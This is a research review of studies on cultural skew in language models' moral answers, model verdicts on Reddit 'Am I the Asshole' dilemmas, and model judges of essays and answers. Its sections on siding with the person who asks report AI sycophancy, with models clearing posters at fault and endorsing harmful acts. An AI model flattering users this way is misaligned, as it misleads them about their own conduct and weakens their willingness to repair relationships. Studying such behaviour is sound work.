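*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared twenty language models' default answers to a questionnaire with those of 517 people in China and 515 in the United States. Ten models came from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2, and ten from American companies, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models rated how well each statement described them.

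Some people give high ratings to everything, so the researchers first adjusted each rater's answers to have the same average and spread. After this adjustment, their measure of similarity between a model and a person equals the correlation r. On average, r was 0.175 higher for American participants than for Chinese participants, and all 20 models were closer to the Americans. The Chinese models were not detectably closer to the Chinese participants than the American models were.

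Care accounts for more of this gap than any other moral foundation. Americans and the models rated the Care statements higher than any others, while the Chinese participants gave them only average ratings. Dropping the six Care statements shrinks the gap from 0.175 to about 0.12, and dropping the Loyalty or Authority statements widens it slightly. Haslett and colleagues attribute the models' American lean to Care, but about two thirds of the gap remains without the Care statements.

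The average of the Chinese participants' ratings was slightly more similar to individual Americans' ratings than to individual Chinese participants' ratings. Perhaps the Chinese participants disagreed more with one another, in which case any profile would match them less well. This can't explain the whole result, because the tilt towards Americans was much larger for all 20 models than for the Chinese average. But it does mean that some of the 0.175 is only weak evidence about the models.

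The other half of the study avoids this problem. It used 19 questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll, on whether acts such as divorce, bribery and euthanasia can be justified. The Chinese average was closer to Chinese people, as expected. Five models refused to answer at least one question every time, but the other 15 were again closer to Americans, by about 0.30. The gap was only slightly smaller for Chinese models (about 0.285) than for American ones (0.315).

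The models and the American respondents found homosexuality and casual sex more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and they found beating children and claiming benefits one isn't entitled to less justifiable. The Chinese models were, if anything, slightly more accepting of homosexuality than the American ones. An earlier study had found that Chinese models expressed collectivist values and American models individualist ones, but Haslett and colleagues point out that the study's only human sample was 30 Chinese university students.

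### What a regional gap in correlation means

*EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) again tested how well models describe a country's moral views, using 20 models from 2020 to 2025. The prompt asked each model to recall the main social norms about a topic in a country, reason about whether the behaviour was acceptable in that culture, and give a score from −1 to 1. The study compared these scores with average answers to the same 19 World Values Survey questions in 55 countries and to eight questions from a 2013 Pew survey in 39 countries.

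The best models matched human responses to the World Values Survey closely. Claude 3 Opus had a correlation of r = 0.90 with those responses and GPT-4o had 0.89, while o1-mini had the lowest, at 0.67. Across all the models, the correlation averaged 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for other regions.

As with Dillion's scenarios, a model can get a high r from easy distinctions. For example, people everywhere condemn terrorism more than divorce. A model that ignored the country and gave each topic its world average would probably still do fairly well, so the r of 0.90 is weaker evidence of knowledge of cultural differences than it seems.

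The regional gap is also hard to interpret, because r depends on how much the human answers vary. Suppose a model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.35 in every country. r will be about 0.82 in a country where average answers to the different topics have a standard deviation of 0.5, but about 0.61 in one where people condemn most of the listed acts and the standard deviation is only 0.27. Western countries are more accepting of several of these acts, such as homosexuality and abortion, so their answers may well vary more. Zewail's study is better evidence that models are less accurate about non-Western countries, because it measured how far apart the actual values were.

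Errors were largest for political violence, terrorism and wife beating. For the best group of models, the average error was 0.41 points for political violence, compared with 0.17 for drinking alcohol. Mohammadi and colleagues counted "don't know" and missing answers as 0, the middle of the scale, so where many people declined to answer, the human average looks more moderate than the opinions people gave.

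### Asking in another language

A model that learned about Indonesian morals from Indonesian text might reflect them when prompted in Indonesian. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) tested this idea with GPT-4o-mini. The study asked the model 13 questions about whether various acts are justifiable, in the languages that the World Values Survey and its European counterpart had used in each country, and compared its answers with those of the people surveyed.

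The answers changed with the language, but they were closest to public opinion in English-speaking and Western European countries. They also showed a smaller difference between WEIRD countries and the rest of the world than the surveys do. Differences between countries within each group were mostly the same as in the surveys or slightly larger.

This convergence comes partly from how the researchers built each country's profile. They weighted the model's answers in each language by the share of the country's survey interviews conducted in that language. In Kenya, 86 percent of interviews were in English, so its profile consists largely of the same English answers as Britain's. Seven countries where all interviews were in Arabic, from Morocco to Iraq, necessarily get the same profile. The weighting is realistic in that a Kenyan who writes to a chatbot in English gets its English answers, but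 it can't show whether the model's Swahili answers resemble the views of Swahili speakers.

The pattern also depended on the subject. GPT-4o-mini condemned tax cheating, bribery and fare dodging almost everywhere, more harshly than people did. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, its answers clustered around those typical of WEIRD countries, which caused most of the convergence. The paper at one point describes these answers as more restrictive than opinion in the rest of the world, but this seems to be a slip, since it also reports that WEIRD countries are more accepting. People in every country mostly rejected political violence. The model was more permissive of it, and its answers varied more between countries than people's did.

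Other work also suggests that changing the language of a prompt doesn't change the culture a model's answers reflect. Haslett and colleagues note that the models in Aksoy's study rated Purity higher in Western languages than in Eastern ones, although other research finds that models' Western bias involves low Purity ratings.

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models in 107 languages. The researchers used Google Translate to translate 460 dilemmas modelled on the Moral Machine, an online survey about self-driving cars. For each of six attributes, such as age and sex, they compared how often a model spared one side with how often people did in the countries where the language is spoken. The distance between the two sets of six proportions can range from 0 to 2.45.

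Only three models, all versions of Llama 3 or 3.1, had an average distance below 0.6. GPT-4o-mini did worst because, in cases where people were divided, it made nearly the same choice every time. For most models, the distance was unrelated to how many people speak a language. Llama 3.1 70B had a distance of 0.58 in English, 0.68 in Spanish and 0.37 in Luxembourgish.

This measure may hide poor understanding, although Jin and colleagues take the result as encouraging. In the Moral Machine data, people favor humans over pets, and more lives over fewer, only about 80% of the time, and these are strong preferences. Choosing at random misses each of the two by 0.3, which alone gives a distance of √(0.3² + 0.3²), or 0.42. Even if people's other four preferences were just as strong, the distance would be only 0.73. A model that understood nothing and always picked the first option would get the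 same score as random choice, because the researchers showed every dilemma in both orders. So a model could be confused by Luxembourgish and still appear about as close to people as it is in English. Llama 3.1 70B spared animals more often in one group of languages, including Georgian and Filipino, than in the others, which could reflect either local values or confusion.

### Four sources of skew

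Training text is the most obvious source. Haslett and colleagues cite an estimate that about half the text on the internet is in English, and companies in China need as much text as companies in the United States. Atari told Dolan that models may estimate moral values more accurately for countries with a freer press, such as the Netherlands and Sweden. These countries are also rich and have long been online, so press freedom may not be the reason.

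Training a model on more local text may not make it better at forecasting local answers. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested three models built for Arabic, Russian and Hindi on survey questions in those languages. None forecast local answers as well as GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the local models were much smaller, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training text from the effect of size.

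The people who give feedback in post-training are another source. Dolan writes that companies often rely on Western reviewers, who bring their own norms. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) reports that models contained information about Middle Eastern and North African values after learning from text and retained it through training on example answers. The information stopped reaching the models' answers during preference training, in which a model learns to produce answers that get better ratings. The loss was 19.8 points larger for Algeria than for Palestine. Cheung and colleagues' finding that the chat version of Llama had biases its raw version lacked is consistent with these results.

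But raters follow instructions, so developers' choices can shape a model's values separately from the raters' own views. Companies commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and avoiding harm is very close to what the questionnaire calls Care. Raters in Shanghai who followed a rule to reward harmless answers could produce a model with a Care score similar to Americans'. Haslett and colleagues suggest this as one reason that Chinese models' values resemble Americans', even though the Chinese government requires models to embed socialist values. Chinese companies may also have trained their models on the output of American models, as OpenAI has alleged of DeepSeek. That would explain how the values spread, but not why the American models had them.

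Developers also decide what a model refuses to discuss, which affects the measurements. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused many of Wedgwood's questions, especially in Arabic, so its score for Arab countries covers only the questions it answered. When Jin and colleagues suppressed refusals in four open models, the models' choices came closer to people's.

The choice of human samples can also hide differences between countries. If a company trains a model on the verdicts of American crowdworkers and researchers then test it against other Americans from an online panel, the model will seem to match people in general. A sample of US readers preferred GPT-4o's advice to a columnist's, but readers in Lagos might not.

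International surveys reduce this problem but don't remove it. The study that developed the second questionnaire covered 25 populations, but its researchers told PsyPost that it included only people "educated enough to complete the surveys online". Zewail and her colleagues also recruited their main sample online, and weighting by age and sex doesn't correct for education. Nigerians who fill in online surveys probably resemble Westerners more than other Nigerians do, so the models' error for Nigeria may be larger than measured.

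Rating habits could have the opposite effect. If people in one country use the top of a five-point scale more freely, they will seem to have more moral concern, and a model whose predictions don't account for this will seem to underestimate it. Haslett and colleagues' adjustment removes the effect of such habits, but it also removes a country's overall level of concern, so a study of that level can't use it. The claim that models underestimate how much Moroccans care about morality is therefore less secure than the claim that models get the balance between Care and Purity wrong.

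### Naming a country in the prompt

The easiest way to bring a model's answers closer to those of people in a given country is to tell it which country the question concerns, and how the prompt does this makes a large difference. Wedgwood and colleagues asked four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey, covering 12 countries and the French-speaking part of the Canadian sample. They measured how far each answer was from the range of answers people in that country gave, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much this distance shrank compared with asking a plain question in English.

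| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language, no country named | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| "I am from [country]" | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| "Answer as if you are from [country]" | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| "How do you think someone from [country] would answer?" | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Changing only the language made three of the four models slightly worse, which agrees with Vicario's result on a newer set of models. Asking for a forecast worked best for every model except Claude, for which all three ways of naming the country worked about equally well.

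GPT-5.4's distance fell only from 0.343 to 0.270, but that may be a good part of the reduction that was possible, because the models gave a single answer to each question. A single answer can't match a divided public. If 60 percent of a country says yes and 40 percent says no, the best possible answer is still 0.4 away.

Forecasting helped all four models most on religion and science. GPT-5.4 came 0.187 closer to public opinion on those questions, 0.111 closer on work and economic fairness, and 0.076 closer on morality. Forecasting helped most for countries that differ from the English-speaking world in well-known ways, such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China. It hardly helped for Britain, Canada and the United States, where the models' plain answers were already closer to public opinion. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated trust in institutions in India, underestimated it in China, and placed low-trust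 countries too close to the middle. It also overestimated how optimistic Argentines and Colombians are about science. The models' forecasts seem to reflect a country's broad reputation more accurately than the details of its public opinion.

Role-play worked less well in Haslett's study too. Having a model role-play a matching nationality raised similarity by 0.014 on the moral foundations statements and 0.038 on the World Values Survey questions, much less than the gaps between Chinese and American respondents. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) reports that adding a paragraph about a country's values barely moved models from their defaults, while describing a single invented person moved them too far.

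An invented person also hides disagreement within the country. Values differ between old and young and between rich and poor, so a prompt about a 60-year-old farmer and one about a student in the capital should give different answers. Neither answer represents the whole country, and the result depends on which person the prompt writer chooses. Asking a model a thousand times what "someone from Jordan" thinks doesn't solve this problem, because the model may give the majority's answer nearly every time. Wedgwood and colleagues also cite earlier work in which naming a country led a model to justify its answers with stereotypes.

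More detailed profiles should help, but only if the model uses the details well. In the whistleblower study, changing a simulated person's age or student status barely changed the ratings. Detailed profiles can also give a false sense of precision, since two women of the same age, income and religion may disagree about divorce.

### Knowing a country's values and acting on them

The studies in this section fall into two groups, with some overlap.

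| Study | What the model had to do | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Zewail and co-authors | Estimate the average person's ratings | Description |
| Mohammadi and colleagues | Score how acceptable an act is in a culture | Description |
| Haslett and colleagues | Rate statements about itself | Default answers, and role-play |
| Vicario and colleagues | Answer survey questions in local languages | Default answers |
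| Jin and colleagues | Choose whom a car should spare | Default answers |
| Aksoy | Rate statements in eight languages | Default answers |
| Wedgwood and colleagues | Answer plainly, for a user, in a role, or as a forecast | Both |

The studies used different questions and measures, so comparing results across the groups would be unsound. The best evidence that models can describe values they don't display comes from studies that tested both, such as Wedgwood's forecasts and *The Culture Within* (2026). In that 2026 study, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models picked a culture's documented behaviour from a list far more often than they produced it when writing freely. Without any cultural information, their free answers matched documented behaviour 22 to 26 points more often for five English-speaking countries than for the other countries. Naming the country reduced this gap to between 7 and 9 points.

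So a lack of cultural knowledge doesn't explain a good part of the skew in default answers. A model that can correctly describe how people in Egypt would handle a family dispute may still advise an Egyptian user as if they lived in Ohio, unless the user mentions Egypt. Multiple-choice tests of cultural knowledge would miss this. But Zewail's results show that better prompting has limits, since the models she tested still made their largest errors in the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa even though the country was specified. Those models are older than GPT-5.4, which did well on religion in Jordan, so newer models may make smaller errors on her questions.

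Whether default answers should match local opinion is a separate question. In many of the countries surveyed, most people say that homosexuality can't be justified. A model that matched them would give a gay teenager the same answer. Many people would object to that, just as many in those countries object to a chatbot that treats it as settled that homosexuality is acceptable. *The Alignment Veto* takes no position on what models should say, but points out that companies already make this choice during training, without asking the people it affects. A model could avoid some of the conflict by describing local opinion when users ask for it, without presenting it as advice, but it would still need a default for users who ask only what they should do.

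## Everyday conflicts judged by an online crowd

When someone asks a chatbot whether they treated their sister unfairly, it gives its default judgment based only on their side of the story. To study how people judge such stories, researchers use "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum with more than 22 million subscribers and the source of the longer stories in ETHICS. Users describe a conflict from their own lives, and readers comment with one of five verdicts: the poster is at fault, the other person is, both are, neither is, or the post leaves out too much to tell. Readers also vote comments up or down, and the verdict in the highest-scoring comment becomes the official one.

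*Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (2022) points out that famous moral dilemmas tend to be clear and dramatic, while the dilemmas on the forum come from daily life. Each popular post also attracts dozens of separate opinions, so researchers can see how much readers disagreed.

The forum's readers are an unusual sample. They write in English, spend time online and don't mind discussing private quarrels in public, and their norms are probably mostly Western. They also read only the poster's account. The official verdict comes from the single comment with the most votes, and an early or funny comment can get more votes than a representative one. Models also train on a lot of Reddit text, so they may have already seen the posts and verdicts they are tested on.

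### Seven models on 10,826 posts

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, gave seven models 10,826 posts from October 2022 to March 2023. As far as they could tell, the posts were written after the models' training text ended. Each model chose one of the five verdicts and explained it in a paragraph. The researchers ran every post three times with each model, except GPT-4, which they ran twice to save money.

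Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha is 1 if two judges always agree, 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance given how often each verdict comes up, and negative if they agree less often than that.

| Judge | Only the other person at fault | Only the poster at fault | Alpha with the forum | Alpha with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | 76.4% | 17% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 12.7% | 0.34 | 0.85 |
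| PaLM 2 Bison | 88.1% | 7.3% | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| Claude Haiku | 86.9% | 8.3% | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.3% | 31.3% | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 7B | 60.8% | 14.7% | −0.03 | 0.41 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1% | 79.2% | −0.29 | 0.37 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.6% | 6.2% | −0.52 | 0.71 |

GPT-4 came closest to the forum's verdicts, but the match was not very close. The published figures imply that it gave the official verdict on roughly 74 percent of posts, while a rule that always blamed the other person would have been right on 76 percent. Such a rule is useless to a poster who wants to know whether they did something wrong, and its alpha would be about −0.1. GPT-4 did pick out some posters who were at fault, but its raw agreement of 74 percent makes it look more accurate than it was.

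The small open models seem to have favored certain answers regardless of the post's content. Llama 2 7B blamed the poster in four posts out of five, and Mistral 7B blamed either everyone or no one in three out of four. Llama 2 7B also almost always chose "(B)" in the dilemmas about self-driving cars.

Most models agreed with themselves far more than with each other. Claude Haiku's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.89 with itself, but no two different models had an alpha above 0.33. Getting the same answer from one model twice is therefore weak evidence that another model would agree. The models were more informative together, because the more of them judged a poster not at fault, the larger the share of commenters who agreed.

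The models reached four different verdicts on a post by a woman who had refused to go into a shop to buy emergency contraception for her 18-year-old sister, who has social anxiety and would have had to ask the staff to unlock it. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 blamed the poster, Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 cleared her, GPT-4 and Mistral blamed no one, and Gemma blamed both sisters. Most of the models weighed the sister's need for support against the benefit of facing her fears. The forum's top commenter blamed the poster, arguing that she could teach that kind of lesson on a trip to buy coffee, but not when her sister risked pregnancy. Most of the models' answers treated the pill much like any other purchase, overlooking the risk on which the commenter based the verdict.

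### When the vote is divided

An official verdict does not show how close the vote was, so *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compared models with the comments on each post. It left out only the small share of comments that did not call the poster right or wrong.

In one of the paper's examples, a poster refuses to pay for a brother's graduate school. The poster can afford it but has two children. Some readers thought family should come first, and others thought the poster owed more to the children. The paper doesn't give the vote, so suppose that 24 of 40 readers find the refusal unacceptable and 16 find it acceptable, which makes the share who accept it 0.4. If a model is asked 40 times and answers "unacceptable" every time, its share is 0 and its distance from the readers is 0.4, although it gave the majority verdict. If it answers "acceptable" 38 times, its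 share is 0.95 and the distance is 0.55. A model that answered "acceptable" 16 times would have a distance of 0.

Russo and colleagues calculated this distance for ten models on 1,618 dilemmas, asking each model as many times as there were human judgments. They used posts from the second half of 2024. To reduce contamination, they had GPT-4o-mini retell each post without the forum's jargon, then dropped every retelling that it recognised as a forum post in any of three checks. Only 7.2 percent remained. This filter tests whether a text looks like a forum post, which isn't quite the same as testing whether a model remembers the story, and the remaining posts may not be typical.

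The average distance was 0.23 to 0.25 for the three OpenAI models (GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini) and 0.29 to 0.33 for the Claude models. Pooling all the models' answers reduced it to 0.22.

These averages are less impressive than they look. The dilemmas fall evenly into five bands, from those that split readers almost in half to those on which nearly everyone agreed. Answering "acceptable" exactly half the time on every dilemma would give an average distance of about 0.25, and so would always giving the majority verdict. The first rule would miss by about 0.45 on the dilemmas where readers agree most, and the second would miss by about as much where they are most divided.

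The models behaved more like the second rule. Their judgments were close to readers' on the clear cases, but on the most divided ones the distance rose to about 0.34 for the OpenAI models. The paper's main finding is that the match gets worse as people disagree more. Much of this follows from models giving nearly the same answer every time, as they did with the kidney patients. On divided cases this answer was usually "acceptable", according to the earlier version of the paper (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025).

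The models also drew on a narrower range of values than people did to justify their judgments. Russo and colleagues sorted the values mentioned into 60 kinds, such as honesty and privacy. The ten most common kinds made up 81.6 percent of the models' mentions but 35.2 percent of people's, and autonomy alone made up 22.3 percent of the models' and 5.5 percent of people's. Some of this gap is expected, because tens of thousands of comments by different people will contain more variety than repeated answers from a few systems. The gap was smaller within single dilemmas. On a measure of variety that runs from 0 (every mention is of the same value) to 1 (all values are equally common), people scored 0.57 and models 0.46.

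Models can come much closer to the spread of human verdicts when the prompt varies the values they judge by. For each topic, such as family or work, the researchers counted how often commenters had mentioned each value. For each answer, they then drew a few values at random in those proportions and told the model to judge by them. The average distance fell from 0.22 to 0.08, which neither of the crude rules could achieve. On 300 new dilemmas, it fell from 0.24 to 0.11. The method needs a large collection of human reasons to draw from, so it would be harder to use for a population that doesn't discuss its conflicts on Reddit.

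### Siding with the person who asks

Russo and colleagues had another reason to retell the posts: on the original text, models matched commenters well when more than 90 percent of them supported the poster, but much less well when more than 90 percent were against. They measured the mismatch with KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of answers split identically. It was 0.12 when commenters supported the poster and above 0.35 when they were against. After the retelling, it was 0.12 and 0.14, respectively.

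This is good evidence of sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with or flatter the person it is talking to. If the models had only disagreed with the forum about what is wrong, they should still have disagreed when judging the retellings. In a separate test, 100 people answered questions about either the original posts or the retellings, and the answers for the two versions mostly agreed, so the retelling seems to have kept the main facts. It may still have removed some of the excuses posters make for themselves. The models may therefore have sided with posters partly because they took those excuses at face value, which would have much the same effect on the user as sycophancy.

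*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, on 2,000 posts whose top comment faulted the poster. On average, the models found 42 percent of these posters not at fault, with individual models ranging from 18 to 65 percent. One poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of trash on a tree branch. The forum's reply was that visitors are expected to take their trash home from parks without bins. GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

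These posts came from older collections, so some were probably in the models' training data. That should have helped the models match the forum's verdict, so contamination can't explain why they so often disagreed with it.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a larger study in *Science*, tested eleven models. It reports that they sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases where the forum had faulted the poster. The human rate was necessarily 0 percent, because the researchers chose only such cases. A second group of readers would also clear some of these posters, especially where the first vote was close. Cheng and colleagues say their result holds with crowdworkers' judgments as the baseline. Even so, the 51 percent mixes flattery with ordinary disagreement. Russo's before-and-after comparison separates the two better.

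The *Science* paper also reports two other tests. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned about 87 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for people. The paper calls this "48% higher", but its chart shows that the difference is in percentage points. On 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models' endorsement rate was 47 percent. Both of the models' rates exclude replies that neither approved nor disapproved. A typical model took a side in only about 1,400 replies to the harmful statements, so it openly endorsed about one statement in ten.

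Models don't always favour the poster. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's study, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 blamed posters more often than the forum did. The models in that study were told to evaluate a post by somebody else, while Cheng's models answered the poster directly. This difference in prompts may matter as much as the difference in models.

### What agreement does to the user

The *Science* paper also reports three preregistered experiments on 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined that they were the poster in one of four conflicts where the forum had blamed the poster and GPT-4o had not. They read a reply that either approved of their actions or criticised them. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own over eight turns with a model set up to be either affirming or critical. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the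 right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The numbers show how much higher or lower the ratings were after affirming replies than after critical ones. The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they knew much more about these conflicts than a short story could include. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received criticism, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received approval.

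Neither a warm tone nor a label saying whether a human or an AI wrote the reply made a detectable difference to these judgments. People who thought a human had written the reply trusted it more and rated it higher, but approval swayed them about as much as it swayed people who thought an AI had written it. Participants also rated affirming replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and were more willing to return for more advice. Some of the preference for AI advice in blind ratings may therefore come from people liking to be told they are right.

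The experiments can't show whether approval made people more stubborn or criticism made them more contrite because, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, no group went without advice. If the difference came mostly from criticism, people who talk to a flattering chatbot may end up no worse off than if they had asked nobody, though they miss out on useful advice.

It is also unclear whether being less willing to apologise is always bad. A crowd had found the participant at fault in the imagined conflicts, but nobody had judged the real conflicts that participants discussed in the live chats. The researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint). Some participants had presumably done nothing wrong, and the critical model may have made them more willing to give an apology they didn't owe. The evidence that flattery harms people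 is therefore stronger for the imagined conflicts, even though the live chats are more realistic. None of the experiments checked whether anyone apologised.

The paper prompted an exchange in *Science* about which people to compare models with. In a letter quoted by Simanaitis Says (2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University calls sycophancy a predictable by-product of training on signals from users. The researchers' reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, accepts that the right human baseline depends on the role people expect an AI to play. An assistant might reasonably agree with its user more often than a neutral outsider would, and many people use the same chatbot in both roles.

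*FIGS* (2026) makes a narrower objection to ELEPHANT, the scoring method from *Social Sycophancy*. ELEPHANT counts a reply as more sycophantic if it acknowledges the user's feelings, which a good friend would also do. Replies from GPT-5.6 Luna that were as cold as possible passed ELEPHANT, but most failed a *FIGS* check for an appropriate amount of validation. This objection doesn't affect the figures of 42 and 51 percent, which depend on whether the model found the poster at fault. *FIGS* also notes that ELEPHANT has a separate moral test that uses paired perspectives. Giving a model each side of the same quarrel is a good way to detect flattery without relying on a crowd's verdict, because a model that tells each person they are right has contradicted itself.

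GPT-5.6 Luna is the newest model in any of these studies, but the replies in *FIGS* were written to test the scoring, so they don't show how much the model flatters users by default. The models that judged forum posts date from 2025 or earlier. The problem may persist in newer models, since GPT-5.5 told people their donation plans were fine more often than human advisers did.

### The majority view, the split or the model's own view

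The majority view is useful to a poster who wants to know how friends will react, and models' answers match it fairly well when nearly everyone agrees. It is a weaker guide to whether the poster did wrong, because the majority heard only one side. On divided questions, giving only the majority view hides the disagreement, as the models' firm answers about kidneys did.

Russo and colleagues think people benefit from seeing several perspectives, particularly when opinion is divided. They had a model combine answers based on different values into a single reply, and asked 100 people to compare it with an ordinary reply on five dilemmas each. People rated the combined reply better at reflecting several perspectives (4.46 against 4.11 on a seven-point scale) and about as clear and useful. They preferred it in 51.6 percent of choices, or about 258 out of 500. Russo and colleagues call this preference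 statistically significant, but chance could easily produce a result like this. Readers seem not to mind a reply that combines perspectives, but there is little evidence that they want one.

Showing both sides can also mislead. If 95 percent of readers would fault the poster, a reply that gives each side equal space makes the case look undecided, and a poster who wants reassurance will find it in the half that defends them.

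There are also reasons for a model to withhold its own view. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, studied 68,000 prompts from public records of chatbot use and found that people increasingly ask models to settle personal questions for them, younger users more than older ones. A separate group of 52 people who donated their chat histories were often unaware of how much they relied on models this way, and unhappy about it once they saw the analysis. The researchers want models to help users think a question through instead.

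But the *Science* paper reports that people often took neutral replies as approval, so a chatbot that lists considerations instead of judging may leave the poster with the bags in the tree thinking they did nothing wrong. When a case is clear, a model should probably say so, even if the verdict goes against the user. When it isn't clear, the model can still give a view and explain why others would disagree.

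A model can also respond with a question about the other side of the story before giving a judgment. In the *Science* experiments, affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person or discuss their perspective. Forum readers who suspect that something is missing can answer that the post doesn't give enough information, and about 2 percent of the official verdicts were of this kind. GPT-4, Llama 2 and Gemma almost never gave that answer across 10,826 posts.

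## Grading the quality of answers, essays and research

In most of the studies so far, models judged what people did. Models also grade what people and other models write, including chatbot answers, school essays and scientific papers. Researchers call a language model in this role a model judge. Model judges are appealing largely because they cost little. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) estimates that scoring 1,000 student essays costs between 12 cents and $7.20, depending on the model.

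### How a model judge works

The prompt usually contains instructions, a scoring guide and the work to be graded. Rangel and Davalos told each model that it was an expert essay rater who should use only the guide provided. They gave it the official description of each mark from 1 to 6, followed by the essay, and asked for a whole-number score and a one-sentence reason.

A judge can also compare two answers and pick the better one or declare a tie. Comparison brings out small differences, but comparing every pair among 100 answers takes 4,950 judgments. Scoring each answer separately takes fewer, though the scores may shift when the judge model changes. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) describe both methods in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* and add that a reference answer helps with grading mathematics. In their small test, GPT-4 accepted a wrong solution in 14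 of 20 cases. That fell to 3 of 20 when GPT-4 first solved the problem separately and then had its own solution in the prompt.

To find out whether a judge is any good, researchers compare its marks with people's, and compare that agreement with the human agreement level. Raw agreement can flatter a judge, because two graders who decide at random will sometimes agree. Suppose two graders each pass half the students. By chance they would both pass a student 25 percent of the time and both fail one 25 percent of the time, so they would agree on 50 percent. If they actually agree on 80 percent, **Cohen's kappa** is

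(0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

If two graders agree on 80 percent of students and chance agreement is 50 percent, their agreement is 60 percent of the way from chance to perfect, a kappa of 0.6. If each grader passes 90 percent of students, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent, and the same 80 percent agreement gives a kappa of about −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

For marks on a scale, researchers often measure agreement with **quadratic weighted kappa**, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size. A two-mark difference counts four times as much as a one-mark difference.

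### GPT-4 as a judge in 2023

Zheng and colleagues made model judges popular with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects from mathematics to role-play. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs. When ties were excluded, GPT-4 as a judge agreed with a person on 85 percent of the pairs, while two people agreed with each other on 81 percent. With ties included, the figures for the first question in each conversation were 66 and 63 percent.

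Some of these comparisons were easy because the six models ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training. GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70 percent for closely matched pairs of models to nearly 100 percent for the most unequal pairs.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on the same benchmark. The judges agreed with people on 79 to 85 percent of pairs, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Much of this gap probably arises because the percentages leave out pairs that people called a tie, while the kappas apparently include them. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't explain all of it. If chance agreement is one third, as they assume, 85 percent agreement would mean a kappa of about 0.78.

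With ties included, GPT-4's 66 percent agreement with people in 2023 corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.49, and the 63 percent agreement between people to roughly 0.45. So the scores on MT-Bench hardly rose in three years. The judges may well have improved, but the benchmark can't measure much improvement because people disagree about its answers.

### Where judges reach the level of experts

On many tasks, recent language models used as judges agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 models with human raters, whose average kappa with one another was 0.80, and found that 27 matched the raters' level of consistency. In Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, 13 models and three doctoral students sorted texts from 14 political science studies using the same instructions. All but one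 older, weaker model agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other, and the models tended to disagree on the same texts as the students did. Clearer instructions raised agreement among both models and students, so some apparent model errors probably come from vague scoring guides.

Language models match human graders especially closely in school mathematics. GPT-5 gave the same mark as human raters on 83.9 percent of answers, with a weighted kappa of 0.95, according to *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026).

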